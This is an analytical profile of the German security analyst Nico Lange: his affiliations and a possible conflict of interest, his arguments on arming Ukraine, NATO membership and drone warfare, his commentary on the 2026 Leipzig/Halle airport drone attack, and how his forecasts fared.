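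The 2026 coverage is a better test, because by then the European Forum Alpbach was listing the consultancy, Rasmussen Global, among his posts. In August the Walsroder Zeitung's *Sicherheitssexperte Nico Lange bewertet den neuen Drohnenfund* (2026) called him a security expert and the founder of IRIS. Gottschling's *Warnung vor Putin-Angriffen bei "Caren Miosga"* (2026), a report on Lange's appearance on a talk show on the public broadcaster ARD, also called him a "security expert". In October the summary of Volmer's interview for the news channel ntv, *Von einer Niederlage der Ukraine kann keine Rede sein* (2026), introduced him as a "Ukraine expert". None of these labels mentions the consultancy. ARD may have said more on air, and short labels leave out most of anyone's career. Still, a viewer who hears "security expert" will probably assume the speaker has no professional stake in the subject.

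Lange's work with Rasmussen Global gives good reason to speak of a conflict of interest. He comments on military aid to Ukraine, drones and the country's chances in the war, while the firm has worked with the Ukrainian leadership and has clients who gain when investment and equipment flow into the country. Someone who advises one side in a war can know a great deal about it, but he is not a detached observer and may find it awkward to criticise the people his firm works with.

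That does not mean the post determines his opinions. In 2010, long before his earliest known work for the firm, he was already writing critically about Russian influence in Ukraine. He has not hidden the connection, which appears in several conference biographies. There is no evidence that he has worked for the firm's drone clients or changed a judgement to suit any client.

Lange's role as an adviser at Rasmussen Global is best described as a potential conflict of interest, and audiences should hear about it when he discusses Ukraine. It matters little when he explains how a type of drone works, but much more when he argues that Germany should send or buy particular weapons or assesses the Ukrainian president's decisions. Editors could add "adviser at Rasmussen Global" to his introduction, and Lange could say whom he advises and whether he is paid for it.

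### The institute in Berlin

The 2026 Alpbach programme gives Lange's main title as founder and director of the Institute for Risk Analysis and International Security (IRIS) in Berlin. It also lists him as a senior fellow at CEPA and a senior adviser at Rasmussen Global, but does not mention the MSC. The Walsroder Zeitung used the institute's German name, *Institut für Risikoanalysen und Internationale Sicherheit*, in August.

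The institute has no connection with the better-known IRIS in Paris, the *Institut de relations internationales et stratégiques*, which the political scientist Pascal Boniface founded in 1991. Both work on international security, so readers can easily confuse them when a reference to "IRIS" gives no city.

SIAF did not mention the Berlin institute in September 2025, so Lange may have founded it between then and the summer of 2026, although he could have set it up earlier without using the title. Information on its funders, staff and publications is not readily available.

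The most important missing information is how IRIS is funded. As director, Lange can choose his own subjects and no longer has to use another institution's name. But an audience that hears only "director of IRIS" cannot tell whether the institute is funded by donations, research grants or paid work for companies and governments. Nothing suggests that arms manufacturers or the Ukrainian state are among its clients, but if they were, that would matter at least as much as his post at Rasmussen Global.

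Lange had probably left the MSC fellowship by the summer of 2026, though this is also uncertain. For years, almost every introduction had listed the MSC first among his titles, and he is unlikely to have dropped so useful a name while he could still use it. However, CEPA's undated biography still includes the fellowship, and neither Lange nor the conference is known to have announced his departure. His biographies also sometimes omit current posts. SIAF left out Rasmussen Global in September 2025, although the Delphi forum had listed it months earlier and Alpbach did so again the following year.

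## What he has argued about the war, drones and German defence

Lange usually reaches the public through other people's programmes and magazines. In August and early September 2026, he commented in at least five places on the discovery of an explosive drone at Leipzig/Halle airport: a press release, the public radio station Deutschlandfunk, the podcast *Thema in Sachsen*, the ARD talk show *Caren Miosga* and the website of the public broadcaster ZDF. Two Saxon newspapers interviewed him for the podcast, and the Walsroder Zeitung in Lower Saxony then ran the interview too.

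He has set out his reasoning more fully in essays for the magazine Internationale Politik and its English edition, Internationale Politik Quarterly.

### German weapons and German aims

One of these essays, *Bringing About Peace with German Weapons*, came out on 16 September 2022, a few days after Ukraine retook the town of Izium in a surprise attack. Lange, then coordinator of the MSC's Zeitenwende initiative, argued that more German weapons could help Ukraine end the war.

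Lange wrote that when the invasion started, politicians in Berlin agreed that Ukraine was lost, because their advisers had compared the strength of the two armies and overlooked how many Ukrainians would fight. Sending arms therefore looked pointless. He argued that arms had made a difference at each stage since. Portable missiles and Turkish drones helped to stop the Russian columns outside Kyiv. In the Donbas, Russian artillery pushed the Ukrainians back until several hundred modern Western guns and HIMARS rocket launchers began hitting Russian depots and command posts. At Izium, the Ukrainians broke through with Polish tanks and howitzers and Australian armoured vehicles.

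Lange called that advance a "proof of concept" for the vehicles Germany could send. Ukrainian assault troops were still riding in minibuses and ordinary cars, while Germany had Marder infantry fighting vehicles and Leopard tanks. He also wanted a production plan instead of improvised deliveries, with orders paid in advance for that winter and the following spring. He accepted that German artillery units might be unable to train with real guns for years as a result.

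In the essay, Lange quoted the government's formula that Ukraine must not lose and Russia must not win, and called it clear, although the subheading said Germany's goals were unclear. He mainly complained that the deliveries did not match the formula. The formula does not settle whether Germany should help Ukraine retake all its territory, including Crimea, or only stop further Russian advances. Lange did not choose between these aims either, though they call for different weapons in different quantities.

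Many opponents of heavy weapons feared that Russia, a nuclear power, might widen the war or even use nuclear weapons if it was losing. Lange wrote that Russia had not attacked Western arms deliveries and that powerful long-range artillery had not led to unlimited escalation. This evidence covered only the steps Western governments had already taken and could not show that the next one would be safe. Five days after the essay appeared, Putin announced a partial mobilisation and said that his threat to use all available means was no bluff. Still, later deliveries of tanks, cruise missiles and fighter aircraft did not lead to war between Russia and NATO, which so far supports Lange's view of the largest risk.

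Lange's hopes for armoured vehicles have been borne out less well. Germany approved Marders and Leopards in January 2023, and Ukraine used both in the counteroffensive it launched that June, which stalled in Russian minefields and trenches in the south. But Lange had asked for the vehicles in September 2022, before Russia had spent a winter digging in. It is impossible to know whether Ukrainian crews could have trained on them in time to exploit that autumn's success.

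### NATO membership and peace

In *Without Ukraine's NATO membership, peace will remain elusive*, a late 2024 interview with Ukraine's state news agency Ukrinform, Lange discussed what would keep the peace once the fighting stopped. He said that Putin wanted to control the whole country and that only NATO membership would show him he could not. He also said that Ukraine could carry out the reforms needed to join the EU only if it was secure, and that investors would wait until it was. He saw "no other alternative" to NATO membership for providing that security.

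NATO membership is attractive because Article 5 of the alliance's treaty treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. But every existing member must agree to admit a new one, and in February 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called Ukrainian membership unrealistic. If Lange is right that peace requires membership, and membership is unattainable, governments can do little except try to persuade each other. Rasmussen's Kyiv Security Compact offered another option, with guarantees meant to protect Ukraine until it could join.

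Membership could also draw the other members into the war. If Ukraine joined while Russia was still attacking it, they would have to fight or break their promise to defend it. Admitting Ukraine after a ceasefire would reduce that danger, but would give Russia a reason to refuse the ceasefire. Supporters often cite West Germany, which joined NATO in 1955 although the Soviet Union controlled the eastern part of the country, but West Germany was not at war. Lange told Ukrinform that peace could not be achieved as long as some in Germany opposed membership, but this does not address opponents' concern about being drawn into the war.

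He had also proposed a smaller step, a 70-kilometre corridor of protected airspace along Ukraine's western border. He argued that NATO countries could shoot down many of the drones and missiles there from outside Ukraine. Some governments were willing, but others were firmly opposed. The plan would keep NATO soldiers off Ukrainian soil, but they would still be firing at Russian weapons over Ukraine, and opponents want to avoid such direct involvement. Lange said he would keep making the proposal because proposals always have to be repeated before anything happens.

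### AI, autonomous weapons and the next war

In an essay for the 2023 special issue of Internationale Politik, Lange recalled asking a Ukrainian commander how Germany and the EU could help. The commander told him to buy every commercial drone from every manufacturer in the world and hand them over, which Lange thought perfectly reasonable. Both sides were using drones in quantities nobody had imagined, often with artificial intelligence (AI) helping them evaluate the data they collected. Lange wrote that it was easy to picture a near future in which algorithms and AI drive autonomous weapons, attacks on power and data networks are routine, and armies fight in cities full of civilians, and that Germany was not prepared for it.

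His main reason was that Germany was buying what it had needed ten years earlier. It was spending on large, complicated systems that would arrive in the 2030s and 2040s, when they would probably be out of date. Ukraine had developed AI-supported systems for combat data within weeks and sent them straight to the front. Lange guessed that what Ukraine had done in ten months would take Germany ten years and cost at least ten times as much. He gave no source for these round numbers, which are best read as rhetoric.

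On air defence, he argued that shooting down a drone worth 20,000 to 50,000 dollars with a Patriot missile worth four million would encourage an enemy more than deter it. This comparison leaves out the value of what the missile protects, and one that saves a power station may be worth its price. But it does show why a country cannot rely on Patriots alone against hundreds of cheap drones.

Lange wanted much faster development and testing, new people in defence procurement and easier access to contracts for start-ups, many of which were taking their technology to the United States. He asked for cheaper air defence and for the Bundeswehr to collect data from all its exercises and operations. He also criticised German universities for keeping "civil clauses", rules that bar military research. He suggested that France and Germany start a European defence technology initiative, warning that otherwise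 some of the most important military technologies would be available only in the United States or China.

Lange did not discuss whether machines should decide on their own whom to attack or whether a person should approve each strike. The omission is striking because the defence ministry had assured parliament in 2020 that people would control its armed drones. In the essay he mentioned the old dispute over those drones only to say that Germany had finally left its "lonely special path" but was now years behind. He also did not say whether Germany should build autonomous weapons or mainly defend itself against them.

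His silence on this does not mean that he opposes human control. But the question bears directly on his argument, because he wants Germany to move faster, and human approval takes time and may depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam. A government that followed his advice would soon have to decide how much control it was willing to give up for speed, and the essay gives no guidance on that.

A further objection, a practical one, is that a large stock of drones bought today could be useless in two years if military technology ages as quickly as Lange believed. His call for constant innovation partly answers this, since it implies buying in smaller batches and keeping factories ready to change their designs. He was also criticising a system he had worked in. Ministers from his party, the CDU, and its Bavarian sister party had run the defence ministry from 2005 to 2021. He wrote that "we"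 had been complacent but did not mention his party's role.

In *Deep Strike Is the New Drones*, a later article for the English edition, Lange applied similar reasoning to missiles. He argued that European countries lacked their own ground-launched weapons for hitting targets far behind the front, and needed to produce them very quickly and in huge numbers. So he does not expect drones to replace all other weapons. By August 2026 he was also worried about drones inside Germany, and said in Deutschlandfunk's *Sprengstoffdrohne in Leipzig* (2026) that the country was not at all up to date in detecting and repelling them.

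### The drones at Leipzig/Halle

On the evening of 4 August 2026, a drone carrying explosives was found near a Ukrainian transport plane at Leipzig/Halle airport, and specialists defused it. The airport is a freight hub that supports Ukraine, and planes for a NATO transport programme fly from it almost every day. Federal prosecutors took over the case two days later. According to Express' *Anschlag durch „fremde Mächte“?* (2026), they said the drone carried professional explosive and a detonator, and that a cargo plane had presumably collided in the air with another drone in the wider area of the airport.

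MOZ's *Drohne am Flughafen* (2026) reported that later that month investigators apparently found a second drone with explosives. Other reports called it the third drone, most likely because they included the drone in the suspected collision.

Lange told Deutschlandfunk on 6 August that nobody had repelled the attack and that only luck had prevented a catastrophe. He was right that no drone defence system is known to have stopped it, and the suspected collision suggests how close it came to causing one. But the aviation site aero.de, which covered the case in *Bundesanwaltschaft zieht Ermittlungen an sich* (2026) and other articles, reported that an airport worker had kicked the drone to the ground. The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, later said that the planners had shown great technical expertise but had apparently left the execution to "low-level" agents. The worker's action and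 the attackers' poor execution may therefore have helped too, though airports cannot rely on either.

Lange linked the find to Russia before the government did, but did not at first claim to be certain. In *Sicherheitsexperte Nico Lange* (2026), a press release from 5 August, he said that it fitted the pattern of Russian hybrid attacks. On 8 August, Tageblatt's *Drohne mit Sprengstoff am Flughafen* (2026) still treated Russian responsibility as an open question, and noted that Chancellor Friedrich Merz had pointed to Russia after drone sightings at German airports the year before.

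By 26 August Lange was more definite. He told the Saxon newspapers that the attackers had used several drones and a system of antennas and relays, for instance to strengthen mobile phone signals. He said that only a few professional groups could manage something on that scale and that everything pointed towards Russia. This is a good reason for suspicion but not proof, because the ability to carry out an attack does not show who ordered it.

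In the same interview he was asked about hexogen, the explosive apparently found on the additional drone, and made the doubtful claim that it was not quite as dangerous as the Semtex on the first one. Hexogen is a main ingredient of common types of Semtex, and pure hexogen is no weaker. The slip does not affect his argument about Russia, and the question was well outside his field.

The government blamed Russia on 1 September. Dobrindt said the drone's configuration, components, explosives and detonator matched those from other Russian operations and from the war in Ukraine, according to ABC News' *Germany blames Russia for last month's attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport* (2026). He said intelligence also pointed to people acting for Russian state bodies, which he did not name. A US intelligence source had already linked the drone to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency,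 according to ABC News' *Explosive drone at German airport linked to Russian military intelligence* (2026).

On 12 September the newspaper Welt am Sonntag reported that secret investigation files named an alleged GRU employee as the organiser of the preparations, according to News.at's *Russischer Militärgeheimdienstler hinter Leipziger Drohnen* (2026). Euronews' *Drone attack on Leipzig* (2026) reported that there were two suspects and that the investigation was continuing.

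These accounts all support Lange's judgement, though they may rest on some of the same intelligence. RTL's *Drohnenanschlagsversuch auf Leipziger Flughafen* (2026) explained that the government was withholding its concrete evidence to protect the investigation, so the public could not check it. Russian responsibility is very likely, but no court had yet tested the case.

There was more disagreement about what Germany should do. In the 30 August edition of *Caren Miosga*, Lange called for harder consequences for Moscow, Gottschling reported. Hanna Notte, a Russia expert also on the programme, agreed that the Kremlin was behind the growing number of hybrid attacks and wanted to weaken support for Ukraine. Two days later the government announced that it would close the Russian consulate in Bonn and end the contract for the Russian House, a cultural centre in Berlin. It also promised stricter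 entry checks for people from Russia, proposals for new EU sanctions and more pressure on the tankers that carry Russian oil in breach of sanctions. Lange's appearance can hardly have caused these measures, since ministries do not prepare them in two days. Around the same time, in ZDFheute's *Experte zu Deutschlands Umgang mit Russland*, he described Germany as too cautious.

In a taz comment, *Nach Drohnen auf Leipziger Flughafen*, Tricarico (2026) agreed that Russia was responsible and that Germany had to act firmly, but warned against overreacting. The foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, had used almost the same words. Their caution is well founded, because hybrid attacks are meant to frighten and divide a country, and a government that retaliates on secret evidence may itself cause some of that fear and division.

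The case for Lange's harder line is deterrence. An incendiary device had already set fire to a freight container at the same airport in 2024, in a plot that Western officials suspect Russian intelligence of organising. Germany's response was too weak to deter another attempt, though a harder response might also have failed.

The case also qualifies an argument Lange made in 2022, when he discounted the risk of escalation partly on the grounds that Russia had not attacked Western arms deliveries. If he is right about Leipzig, Russia has since tried to attack the supply route covertly, inside Germany. His essay did not anticipate this consequence of supporting Ukraine, although a covert attack is far short of the nuclear war his opponents feared.

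### Forecasts and outcomes

In the September 2022 essay, Lange expected Ukraine to use its momentum to advance further. It took Lyman on 1 October and Kherson on 11 November. He also warned that the struggle over power stations and heating was intensifying and that Ukraine would soon need much more help to protect them. On 10 October Russia began a series of large missile attacks on the electricity grid. Both forecasts were correct, although the fighting around Kherson and the first strikes on power plants had already started when he wrote.

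He was wrong about how badly the defeat at Izium had damaged Russia. He wrote that it could no longer attack the Donbas from the north or supply large parts of its troops. The Russian front held that winter, and in 2023 Russian forces were attacking again towards Kupiansk and Lyman. He also thought that Moscow, in a moment of weakness, might very soon offer talks or declare a ceasefire, and he urged Germany to stay on Ukraine's side if it did. Instead Putin called up 300,000 reservists and declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia, both within two weeks. The only ceasefire Russia declared in the following months lasted 36 hours, over Orthodox Christmas.

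Lange had presented the ceasefire only as a possibility, so that was a smaller error than his unqualified claim about Russian supplies. In both cases he underestimated how far Moscow would go to recover from a setback, much as in 2010 he had underestimated how far Yanukovych's government would go against Tymoshenko.

He was more sceptical in late 2024, when Donald Trump was promising to end the war quickly. Lange told Ukrinform that he had seen nothing that would really stop Putin and no reason to believe that Trump's statements would work. Many other analysts made the same forecast, and it was right. On 12 September 2026, almost twenty months into Trump's second term, Euronews reported that Russian attacks had killed at least 11 people in Ukraine.
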